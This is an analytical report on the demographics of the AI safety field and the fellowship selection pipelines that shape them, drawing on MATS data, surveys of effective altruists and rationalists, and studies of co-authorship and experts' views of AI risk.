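*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 796 AI workers, conducted between November 2023 and March 2024. About 19% of respondents had thought several times a year or more about leaving their employer for reasons to do with diversity and inclusion. The published percentages imply that this was true of about 15% of men and 21% of everyone else, a group made up mostly of women. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

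The difference in daily treatment was much clearer. By the same calculation, about 56% of the mostly female group and 30% of men had experienced microaggressions, meaning small slights or insults linked to their identity.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found that most respondents were satisfied with their employers overall, but reported continuing problems with how employers handle misconduct. The 67 respondents from Google DeepMind rated their employer slightly higher than others rated theirs, though the difference could be due to chance. The survey spread mainly through groups for women and minorities in AI, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. But it asked only about current or recent employers, and would have missed most women who had left the field long before.

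Women who leave technology jobs in Europe do so mainly because of workplace culture, according to a McKinsey survey reported by Euronews (2026). Just under half of the women had experienced sexism or bias in the past year, and 82% said they had to prove themselves more than their male colleagues. But some reasons for leaving have little to do with gender. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, interviewed AI workers from minority groups. One described being pushed to "pick a role" after losing a place in an interdisciplinary organisation, while another stayed because of the mission, a good manager and a great team. Many safety researchers care strongly about the mission, which may keep some of them in jobs they would otherwise leave.

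Women have reported serious mistreatment in the communities around AI safety. In February 2023, Time magazine reported allegations by seven women connected with effective altruism, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The next month, Bloomberg reported that women in the overlapping Bay Area circles of rationalists, effective altruists and safety researchers described harassment and abuse as common there. These circles are close-knit, so a woman may have to complain about someone who could affect her next job or grant.

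The Centre for Effective Altruism already had a community health team, which takes complaints and can bar people from events. After the Time article, one of the men it described acknowledged his conduct and resigned from the board of the centre's parent charity. The charity hired an outside law firm to investigate. On the rationalist side, the Center for Applied Rationality had published an account in 2018 of its mistakes in handling complaints about one man. Some community members replied to the 2023 articles that organisers had already acted on several of the cases, and that neither article showed misconduct to be more common in the community than elsewhere. The second point is fair, since neither magazine had a representative sample, but it doesn't answer the women's complaints, and newcomers may stay away even without evidence that misconduct is more common there.

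Finding out whether women leave AI safety more often than men would require tracking the same people for several years. MATS surveys its alumni but warns that participation is voluntary and that mostly engaged and successful ones respond (MATS, 2026). Three years after each of these four cohorts, MATS could instead look up everyone who passed and ask those who had left the field why. With 77 women and 194 men, a difference of about 11 percentage points in the share still working on safety would be large enough to distinguish from chance.

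## Measuring ethnicity, age, education and social class

MATS can compare men and women because both groups are large and people in most countries describe their gender in similar terms. Comparing people by ethnicity, age or education is much harder. There is almost no data on social class because AI safety organisations rarely ask about it.

### Ethnicity

Ethnic categories differ between countries. Official American statistics group people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent as Asian, and until 2024 federal rules classed Arabs and Iranians as white. Brazil's census records colour, while French law generally bars organisations from collecting data on race. A Han Chinese researcher who moves from Beijing to Berkeley becomes part of an ethnic minority.

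Any worldwide figure therefore depends on which countries the count covers. Suppose a quarter of the 604 people on McAleese's technical list are not white, and each of China's 28 key groups has five full-time safety researchers. Adding the Chinese researchers missing from the list would raise the non-white share to 38%, even though nobody had joined or left the field.

Non-response can distort the figures just as badly. In June 2024 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, invited 40,210 fellows, authors, reviewers and others to fill in an anonymous diversity survey, and 3,623 (9%) did (*Diversity data 2023/24*, 2025). If ethnic minorities made up a fifth of the respondents to such a survey but were twice as likely as others to respond, they would be only 11% of the people invited.

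MATS has asked applicants about race since winter 2024–25, but the data can't establish whether selection treats racial groups equally. MATS warns that most racial groups are too small for reliable comparisons within a cohort and that many answers are missing for cohort 9.0 (winter 2025–26). If four of a group's 50 applicants pass, its pass rate is 8%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19%. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 4% and 8%, MATS would need about 550 applicants in each group. Even women numbered only 430 in the largest cohort. Combining cohorts would help, but the missing answers in 9.0 would then affect the total.

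Community surveys are also a poor guide to the field's ethnic makeup. Three-quarters of respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists were white, but many safety researchers don't belong to that movement, and many of its members don't work on AI.

Staff data would be the best source. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report* (2025) breaks down the British AI institute's employees by personal characteristics and pay band, and covers its fellows and interns too. A non-profit with 30 staff can't publish that much detail without identifying people. But several such non-profits could send their figures to an outside body, which would publish only the combined totals.

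### Age and seniority

Most of the roughly 125 alignment researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 were under 30. The survey probably overrepresented newcomers, which matters more for age than for most traits. For example, if 75% of newcomers (people with less than two years in the field) and 30% of everyone else were under 30, then with newcomers making up 60% of the sample, 57% of respondents would be under 30. If newcomers were really about 38% of the field, the same rates would put 47% of the field under 30, which is less than a majority.

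Job advertisements give more recent but indirect evidence. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) lists 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years.

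These eight organisations advertise about 24 early-career posts a year, if each post stays open for two months, while the field's fellowships produce at least 2,000 graduations. There are many other employers, and some never advertise, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Employers seem to want people several years older than the typical new fellowship graduate.

AI may widen this gap. The managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They said senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors often accepted.

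### Degrees and universities

Education is the best documented of these traits, thanks to MATS, which has published the education level of its applicants since summer 2024.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total, with "no college" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
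| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree fell by nine percentage points, although MATS concluded from these figures that it had grown. Between the first and fourth cohorts, the number of applicants at bachelor's level fell from about 520 to 450, while the number at doctoral level rose from about 240 to 360.

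The apparent sharp drop in doctoral applicants in summer 2026 is probably an error. A quarter of that cohort has no education level in the table, yet the bachelor's and master's shares barely changed. If that quarter were all at doctoral level, the doctoral share would be 33%, roughly in line with the earlier trend.

Figures for admitted applicants are older or cover small groups. MATS reported that 13% of its 60 fellows in summer 2023 had a PhD and another 10% were studying for one. Among early alumni who answered a survey for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD.

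At ARENA, the London training programme, 12 of the 26 people who finished in summer 2026 had a doctorate or were working towards one. ARENA calls this its most academically senior cohort so far, with people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and fewer software engineers than before. The programme received 571 applications and made about 30 offers. Tougher competition may be raising the qualifications of successful applicants, but one cohort of 26 is not enough to establish a trend.

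There is less information on which universities people attended. Almost 30% of respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists had attended a university ranked in the top 25. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers, found elite universities at the centre of the co-author network. They ranked above Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for how well connected they were to other well-connected institutions, even though each company had produced more papers. The ranking covers where authors worked rather than where they studied. The analysts also chose the papers by hand as the ones practitioners see as essential, which may have favoured famous institutions.

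### Social class

No AI safety organisation seems to have published data on its researchers' parents, such as their jobs, income or education. The share of researchers who grew up poor, or who were the first in their family to attend university, is unknown.

Academics tend to come from better-educated families than the rest of the population. AI safety draws many of its researchers from universities, so its class composition is probably not much more balanced than academia's, although the field has more entry routes that don't require a doctorate.

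The time and money required to get in can be measured. One applicant in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spent 22 hours applying to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work trial. That is more than half a working week, unpaid, for one programme, and the applicant also had to find two referees. Someone with a full-time job and children would have to find those hours at night, and most people apply to several programmes.

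Money is less of a problem once someone has a place. MATS pays a stipend of about $11,500 over ten weeks and also covers living costs. Afterwards the income stops, and a job may not follow. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. One reader replied that a second fellowship can be a sensible part of a career change. It also means more months of temporary work, often in another city, which is easier for people with savings or well-off parents.

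Reapplying also seems to help. In summer 2026, MATS mentors included 15.2% of returning applicants in their rankings of candidates they wanted, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* suggests several reasons, including that people who came close are more likely to reapply. Some applicants surely used the time between applications to learn more or finish a paper. Asking applicants about their parents' education and how they supported themselves during that time would show whether the chance to do this depends on class.

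### How prestige works as a filter

About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in summer 2026. Spending an hour on each application would take one person more than a working year, so reviewers have to rely on signals they can read quickly. Some of these signals reflect ability, while others reflect personal connections or similar opportunities the applicant has already had.

In the central review that MATS introduced that summer, a language model first screened out weak applications. It then scored the rest, and about 600 applicants went on to the mentors. For the main technical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it came from a distant one. An applicant from a distant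 field who had full marks in all three categories before this adjustment would therefore get 80% of the maximum.

MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ranking (MATS, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*). It wanted to find people who were drawn to safety work for the right reasons. But newcomers who care just as much may score lower because they have read less of the field's writing.

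Referees are even more clearly linked to personal networks. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Applicants with such a referee were 11% of the pool but 26% of those ranked. Many were probably stronger candidates, since someone in the field had already chosen to work with them. But applicants usually need an earlier course, job or fellowship to get such a referee.

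One success can thus lead to the next. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* arranges the programmes as a ladder, with SPAR and ARENA in the middle and MATS and Anthropic's fellowship near the top. In a 2025 survey, 30 MATS alumni said the programme had helped them by strengthening their CV, 21 by giving them a reference from their mentor, and 32 by improving their research or technical skills.

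People don't need to have done one fellowship to get into another. Only 15% of the MATS alumni Clay found listed an earlier fellowship, although people may leave less prestigious ones off their profiles. Pivotal, another research fellowship, tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor often matters more than their overall background.

Personal contact can also correct mistakes. The applicant who logged those 22 hours first received an email rejecting them from every SPAR project. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and got in touch, and the applicant eventually joined. A candidate no mentor remembered would have had no reason to question the email.

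### How well credentials predict research

The main argument for strict selection is that supervision is scarce. Employers told MATS that they therefore could not risk hiring mistakes. Academic references did little to help them because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

This defence works only if the signals predict good research. Reviewers relied partly on a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined the test in three cohorts. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted applicant had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. Among people who became fellows, however, the scores had almost no relationship with their mentors' later ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match).

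Coding ability may still matter despite these results. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, most of whom did fairly well on the test, and the effect of a trait is hard to see when everyone has a similar amount of it. Those admitted with low scores presumably had other strengths, which would hide the effect further. The test could be useful for turning away people who can't program, but it seems to be a poor way to choose among good candidates.

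Using everything in the application improves predictions of mentors' ratings somewhat. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined education level, test scores and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' judgements. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across the three cohorts. (MATS summarises this as less than 25%, which is true of only the first cohort.) These figures overstate the features' predictive power, because with so many features and fewer than 70 fellows in each cohort, random numbers would have explained perhaps 10 to 15% of the variation in the later two.

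The evidence on referees is mixed. In cohort 9.0, fellows with a referee at a safety organisation received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a referee from academic AI averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one, although applicants with such referees were more likely to be chosen in the next cohort. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers only 86 fellows, so chance could explain either difference in ratings. Knowing whether a fellow had a safety referee did not improve on predictions from the reviewers' scores alone.

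MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that past publications were the strongest single predictor of publications after the program in two cohorts. But candidates from well-funded university groups have had more chances to publish, so a publication record partly measures past opportunity.

Mentors' ratings are a rough measure of research performance. Fellows who score well on one part of the rating tend to score well on the others, so mentors may be recording a general impression. Mentors also chose the fellows they rate.

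Strict filters probably miss some good candidates. In 2026 MATS sent mentors 14 people whose overall scores were too low but who had done well on coding, and mentors ranked five of them. They ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had qualified normally. Another 14 had failed the central review but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process. Eight of them were ranked, mostly through that process, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. Being ranked doesn't show that someone will do good research, but mentors could consider these people only because someone made an exception. MATS could learn much more by admitting a few people at random from just below its cutoff each time and comparing their work with that of the people just above it.

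## Tracing the composition to its sources

AI safety could have inherited its shortage of women and its concentration in a few countries from effective altruism and the rationalist community, or from machine learning, where many of its technical researchers trained. The gender balance of newcomers doesn't help to identify the source, because effective altruists and machine-learning researchers have almost the same share of women. Geography, recruitment and the gender balance of senior people are better evidence. They suggest that the older safety organisations still resemble the communities that founded them, while most people who now publish safety papers come from machine learning.

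### Effective altruists, rationalists and machine-learning researchers

About 2,080 people answered the 2024 survey of effective altruists. Of these, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 75% were white. The median age was 31. The largest share lived in the United States (34.4%), followed by Britain (13.5%), Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%). About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries.

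The effective altruism movement used to be younger and whiter. The median age was 25 in 2014, and 88.5% of respondents were white in 2017. Men's share has fallen only a little from 75.9% in 2014, and nearly all of the drop came before 2019. Someone who moved from effective altruism into AI safety ten years ago, and is now senior enough to hire, came from a less diverse group than today's recruits.

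Nobody knows the movement's true membership, so the organisers can't tell how representative their respondents are. They suspect that less involved people answer less often. The number who gave their gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. Where the organisers advertise also affects the answers, because many respondents came through a few channels: 29% through a direct email, 18.5% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. When those who came through the blog are left out, the share of respondents who credit it with helping them get involved falls from 25% to 17%.

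Most effective altruists don't do research, so the whole movement is only a rough comparison. About 20% of the men and 14% of the women surveyed gave research as their main career strategy. Counting only men and women, women are 28% of the survey as a whole. If these rates hold for everyone who gave a gender, women are about 21% of those who plan to do research.

The surveys of rationalists describe readers of two websites. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had 5,975 respondents, of whom about 5,500 let the blog publish their answers. To protect their privacy, the public file rounds ages to the nearest ten years. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a LessWrong post that uses the file, reports a mean age of 37.6 and a median of 40, but the rounding makes that median nearly meaningless. LessWrong's users are younger, with a median age of 29 in a 2023 survey of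 about 550 respondents. Half of those respondents lived in the United States and 6% in Britain. In *2022 Survey Results*, 83% of LessWrong respondents were white, but fewer than 200 people answered that question.

Rationalists are probably more male than effective altruists. The writer who compared the blog's readers with the general population guessed from rationalist meetups that 80% to 90% of rationalists are men. The survey of effective altruists also suggests a male skew among rationalists, since 24% of men but only 11% of women said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved.

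This is another reason to doubt Berg and colleagues' finding that only about 10% of alignment researchers are women. They recruited respondents through LessWrong, so their survey may describe the site's readers better than it describes the field.

Women made up 28% of American AI authors and inventors in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which is close to their share among effective altruists (26%) and MATS applicants (29%). A fellowship that recruited typical machine-learning researchers instead of effective altruists would therefore hardly change its gender balance.

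It might change the mix of nationalities a great deal. The research group MacroPolo traced the education of authors with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. About 47% took their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, although 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and the figures are four years old. Still, a group in which nearly half studied in China is very different from one that is three-quarters white.

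No safety organisation seems to publish its staff's nationalities, but one could look up where the technical staff of the largest employers took their first degrees. If only a few per cent had studied in China, ordinary recruitment from machine learning would not explain the makeup of these staff well.

### What geography suggests

| Population | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
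| Respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists | 34% | 14% | Under 4% |
| English-language safety articles, broad definition, 2019 to 2024 | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| Papers on AI bias, by the first author's country | 49% | 7% | 7% |
| Staff of the 25 largest safety employers on McAleese's list, 2025 | 43% | 33% | 0% |

The last row lists staff under the country of their employer's main office, except for the 14% at dispersed organisations, who are not assigned to a country. On McAleese's full list, China has 4%.

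Britain stands out because its share of staff at the large safety employers is several times its share of published research. Effective altruism developed in Oxford, which could explain the difference, but so could decisions by a government and a company, since the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind employ 115 of the 214 British staff. Without them, Britain's share falls to 18%, which is much closer to its share of effective altruists than to its 4% share of safety articles. Of the other 99 people, 59 work at GovAI and Apollo Research, which both have roots in effective altruism.

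The American share is less informative about effective altruism's influence, because research on AI bias owes little to the movement and is even more concentrated in the United States.

### Student groups and a shared funder

In 2023 the funder Coefficient Giving asked 329 people to name, in their own words, up to four things that had most influenced their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences, and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Asya works on the funder's training and recruitment team, and 60% of respondents named something the team was funding.

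The respondents included staff of AI labs and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Some worked on other catastrophic risks. The 60% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because Coefficient Giving chose the sample and ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. The funder is more likely to have heard of someone who came through a group it funds than someone who moved into safety from a robotics laboratory. People may also name an influence that only led them to make a decision sooner than they otherwise would have.

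Individual histories show how the steps connect. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, took part in MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. Ryan Kidd read LessWrong at school and helped run an effective altruism group while doing a physics doctorate in Queensland. He joined the MATS pilot, sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and has helped lead it since late 2022. Asya chose people whose work she considered important, so these stories can't show how often the route succeeds. The two sources also overlap, since Hobbhahn came from effective altruism and trained in machine learning.

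The funder's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, university groups, MATS, and the shared offices Constellation and LISA. The same funder could therefore help pay for a student's university club, careers advice, fellowship and desk in a shared office. This makes the route easier to follow, but if the funder's staff know little about universities in, say, Indonesia, students there may miss out at every stage.

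Effective altruists in one survey most often reported attending Oxford (4.7%), Cambridge (3.5%) and Harvard (2.4%). The survey's organisers attribute this partly to heavier outreach at these universities, so some of AI safety's link with elite universities probably comes from where people chose to set up groups.

Different channels also bring in different people. Among effective altruists, 22% of non-white respondents first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of white respondents. Women were more likely than men to say personal contacts had helped them get involved (52% against 43%). Personal networks seem to have been relatively good at bringing women into this movement, though such networks can also exclude people. LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten brought in mostly men.

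The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong also fell, from 39% in 2014 to below 10% by 2024. This probably helped make newer recruits less like the earliest safety researchers.

### References and connections

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that a referee at a safety organisation is the type most strongly associated with an applicant's success. Of the MATS applicants with such a referee, 19.6% were ranked, compared with 7.2% of those without. For a referee in academic AI, the rates were 11.3% and 7.1%. Applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI did worse than those without one (4.4% against 9.2%), probably in part because they had less relevant experience.

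These differences don't measure the effect of the reference itself. Among applicants who reached the final stage in the main technical track, having a safety referee only weakly predicted whether mentors would rank them. Someone using it to pick out the ranked applicant from a random pair, one ranked and one unranked, would be right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

References could change the gender balance only slightly at this one stage, according to a rough calculation. Suppose women were 20% of applicants with a safety referee and 30% of the others, which would make them 28.9% of all applicants. With the actual ranking rates, they would be 27.4% of those ranked. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points because just one applicant in nine had such a referee. References probably matter more when organisations hire.

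In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 24 people said the programme gave them professional connections. Alumni also named skills, stronger résumés and mentor references. MATS concluded that alumni mentioned connections and credentials more often than skills. That is true when connections and credentials are counted together, but skills were the most common single answer.

### AI safety as an epistemic community

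In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer a broader account of how the founders' influence lasts. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

They examine four activities that hold it together: career advice and discussion on web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Hobbhahn's early career was similar. Because members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations,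 the community can influence decisions in places where few people would call themselves effective altruists.

This helps explain why the culture could outlast a particular donor or website. FTX's money paid for a large expansion in 2022, but most of the community's institutions survived the exchange's collapse that year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths.

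The founders may also have passed on ideas about which work deserves respect. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that most of the people who started effective altruism and rationalism were academics or individual contributors at technology companies, so their successors admire original research more than building and running organisations. That could affect women in particular, because in the 2024 survey 13% of women and 8% of men planned careers based on organisation-building skills, while research was more popular with men. Nobody seems to have tested this in safety organisations.

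According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper warns that everyone in the community could come to think alike. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their tests so that outsiders can challenge the results. These measures would do less to help outsiders get jobs in the field.

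The main limit of Ahmed and colleagues' evidence is that it comes from places where the community gathers. It can show how the community recruits members and spreads ideas, but not what share of safety researchers belong to it. For example, a professor in Seoul who publishes on jailbreaks may never have read the community's forums.

### AI ethics as a comparison

AI ethics is a useful comparison because it draws on many of the same computer science departments but has few ties to effective altruism. Features the two fields share are more likely to come from machine learning or academia in general.

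A field can become heavily American without effective altruism, as research on AI bias has. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias and found that 48.7% had a first author in the United States. China had 51 papers, Britain 47 and India 20, and most of Africa and Latin America was nearly absent. The American share was higher, at 58%, in general work on fairness, which supplies many of the definitions and methods that researchers use in areas such as health care. The team found papers partly by searching databases and following citations, which may favour well-known English-language work.

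In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), Joshua Tint found a different pattern for gender. He took the 50 most prominent authors for each of 15 keywords in language technology and looked up the pronouns on their public profiles. Women were 34% of the authors for fairness, bias and ethics, and 18% for the other twelve topics, such as machine translation and speech recognition. With 150 and 600 authors in the two groups, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fairness research was less balanced geographically, with 10% of its leading authors working in Asia, compared with 27% for the other topics.

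Tint suggests that people who have experienced bias may be more likely to study it, that women may follow role models into the subject, and that supervisors may prefer students like themselves. He didn't test these explanations. But the numbers show that the gender balance in machine learning can vary greatly between topics, so a safety organisation can't treat it as fixed.

They also allow a fairer comparison for senior people. Women were about 8% of MATS mentors in winter 2023–24, less than half their 18% share of leading authors in mainstream language technology. That is only one cohort, and interpretability might have fewer senior women than translation for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Still, the gender imbalance in machine learning doesn't seem to fully explain why so few mentors were women. Recruitment from the early rationalist community could plausibly explain part of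 the difference.

Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author links are between researchers in the same field. Their figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) imply that the share would be about 51% if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels.

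Part of the separation follows from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to a field by counting keywords in their papers, so two people who write only with each other automatically get the same label. Shuffling the labels doesn't remove this problem. Labelling people by something independent of their papers, such as their doctoral department or first employer, would give a better test.

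Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence is typical of the whole co-author network rather than a result of the division between the fields.

Their definition of safety includes robustness and explainability, which many researchers with no connection to the safety community also study. The divide they measured may be as much between technical machine learning and social research as between effective altruists and their critics.

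### New papers from outside the old network

In the count of conference papers, the share of safety papers with a traceable tie to the known safety network fell from just over half in 2019 to 16% in 2026. This is the best evidence that the founders' influence is shrinking.

*Whose Safety?* confirms that the growth has been in mainstream machine learning. It found 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 papers from the whole period, 97% appeared at general machine-learning and language-technology conferences, and 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Someone with an ordinary machine-learning education can take up any of these subjects without joining a fellowship or reading a forum. Only 28 papers dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which are closer to the worries that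 brought the founders into the field.

The founders may have influenced researchers who have no recorded ties to them. A doctoral student, for example, may take up interpretability because of a paper from Anthropic and never appear in any list of fellows or grants. Recorded ties can also overstate influence, since a machine-learning professor counts as connected after accepting a single grant from a safety funder.

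MATS mentors and grant-makers select people to enter the field every few months. Publishing a paper gives no such influence, and a professor with one paper on jailbreaks may go back to computer vision the next year. The old network could therefore produce a small and falling share of the papers and still decide who gets many of the full-time jobs. This would explain why the organisations' staff resemble the effective altruism community more than the people publishing papers do.

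A researcher could find out by comparing everyone who joined each of the 25 largest employers before 2020 with everyone who joined since 2024, using their public histories to check for an effective altruism group, a safety fellowship or a safety grant before they were hired. If the share with such a history had fallen, as it has among papers, the field's jobs would also be opening up to the rest of machine learning. If it had stayed high, the newcomers would be publishing safety research without much say in who is hired to do it.

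## Testing whether composition changes which risks are studied

Supporters of a more diverse field often argue that different people would study different risks. This requires that people from different backgrounds judge AI's risks differently, and that their judgements affect what they research despite the influence of funders, employers and available methods. Surveys have found that men and women differ in how they judge AI's risks, but only for some risks. Most of the evidence on whether researchers' backgrounds affect their choice of topic comes from other sciences, and nobody seems to have separated AI safety researchers' own priorities from those of their funders and employers.

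### How background affects experts' views of risk

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of AI experts in the United States. The researchers compiled a list of authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, and 1,013 people responded, a response rate of 12%. About 74% were men and 21% women. The table compares the experts with a representative sample of 5,410 American adults.

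| Answer | Men, experts | Women, experts | Men, public | Women, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |

The 27-point gap between male and female experts in the first row is much too large to be chance. McClain and colleagues call the gender difference wider among experts than among the public, which is true in percentage points. The ratios are similar, though, with women in both groups slightly more than half as likely as men to expect a positive effect.

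Expertise mattered more than gender. Female experts were more positive about AI than men in the general public on all four questions. Recruiting more people from outside AI would therefore probably change the field's views more than recruiting more women from within AI.

Some of the gender gap may come from what the experts work on. Pew's list included large technical conferences and the main AI ethics conferences, where women are probably better represented. Suppose 65% of technical researchers and 25% of ethics researchers expected a positive effect, regardless of gender. If 10% of the men and 40% of the women worked on ethics, men would be 12 points more optimistic than women overall. That would explain less than half of the actual gap.

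In Pew's survey, women were much more worried than men about misuse of data, bias and inaccurate information, but roughly as worried as men about impersonation and job losses. The survey's list of specific concerns did not include loss of control or biological attacks, so it can't show whether women worry more about the risks that define AI safety in the narrow sense. The survey also had too few Black and Hispanic experts to compare groups by race.

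Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about catastrophes in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks. For the risks they knew about, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. Assuming governments and companies took no new measures, the average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for concentration of power.

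The experts disagreed widely about priorities. When they named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists. A different panel could easily have produced a different ranking. This panel was 68% male, and of the 211 members who gave a region, 167 named North America or Europe and two named Africa.

Saeri and colleagues don't report ratings by gender or region, but they have published their data. If the file includes raters' gender and region, anyone could compare the groups. The first-round ratings would be best for this, because people's opinions tend to converge after they read each other's answers. With 71 women and 184 men, a gap of about 12 percentage points in how often they chose weapons and cyberattacks would be distinguishable from chance, but comparing Africa with Europe would be impossible.

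Not every study finds a gender difference. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), 139 students rated six risks, including bias, job displacement and autonomous weapons, and men's and women's average ratings were almost identical. A sample of that size could miss a small difference but probably not a large one.

Evidence on region is older, and it is less direct because it concerns the timing of AI progress rather than its dangers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for North Americans.

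Anyone comparing regions also has to decide whether to classify researchers by where they come from or where they live. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, 49% came originally from Asia but only 18% lived there. At least 167 of the 265 researchers of Asian origin must have lived elsewhere, and they may have adopted some of their colleagues' views there. Institutions in different countries can also reach similar conclusions about which risks to study. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, tested models for most of the same dangers as American labs.

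Changing the field's composition would shift its average view only modestly, even if groups' views differed widely. The shift equals the change in a group's share multiplied by the difference in views. If women rose from 28% to 50% of a field with the 27-point gender gap Pew found, the share expecting a positive effect would fall by about six points (0.22 × 27). Averages can understate the effect on research, though, because a few people can start work on a neglected risk.

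### From views to research topics

In AI safety, the most direct evidence on topic choice comes from 719 people who applied to MATS for summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 and gave their gender. Men were most overrepresented among applicants interested in mechanistic interpretability, and women among those interested in governance. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI.

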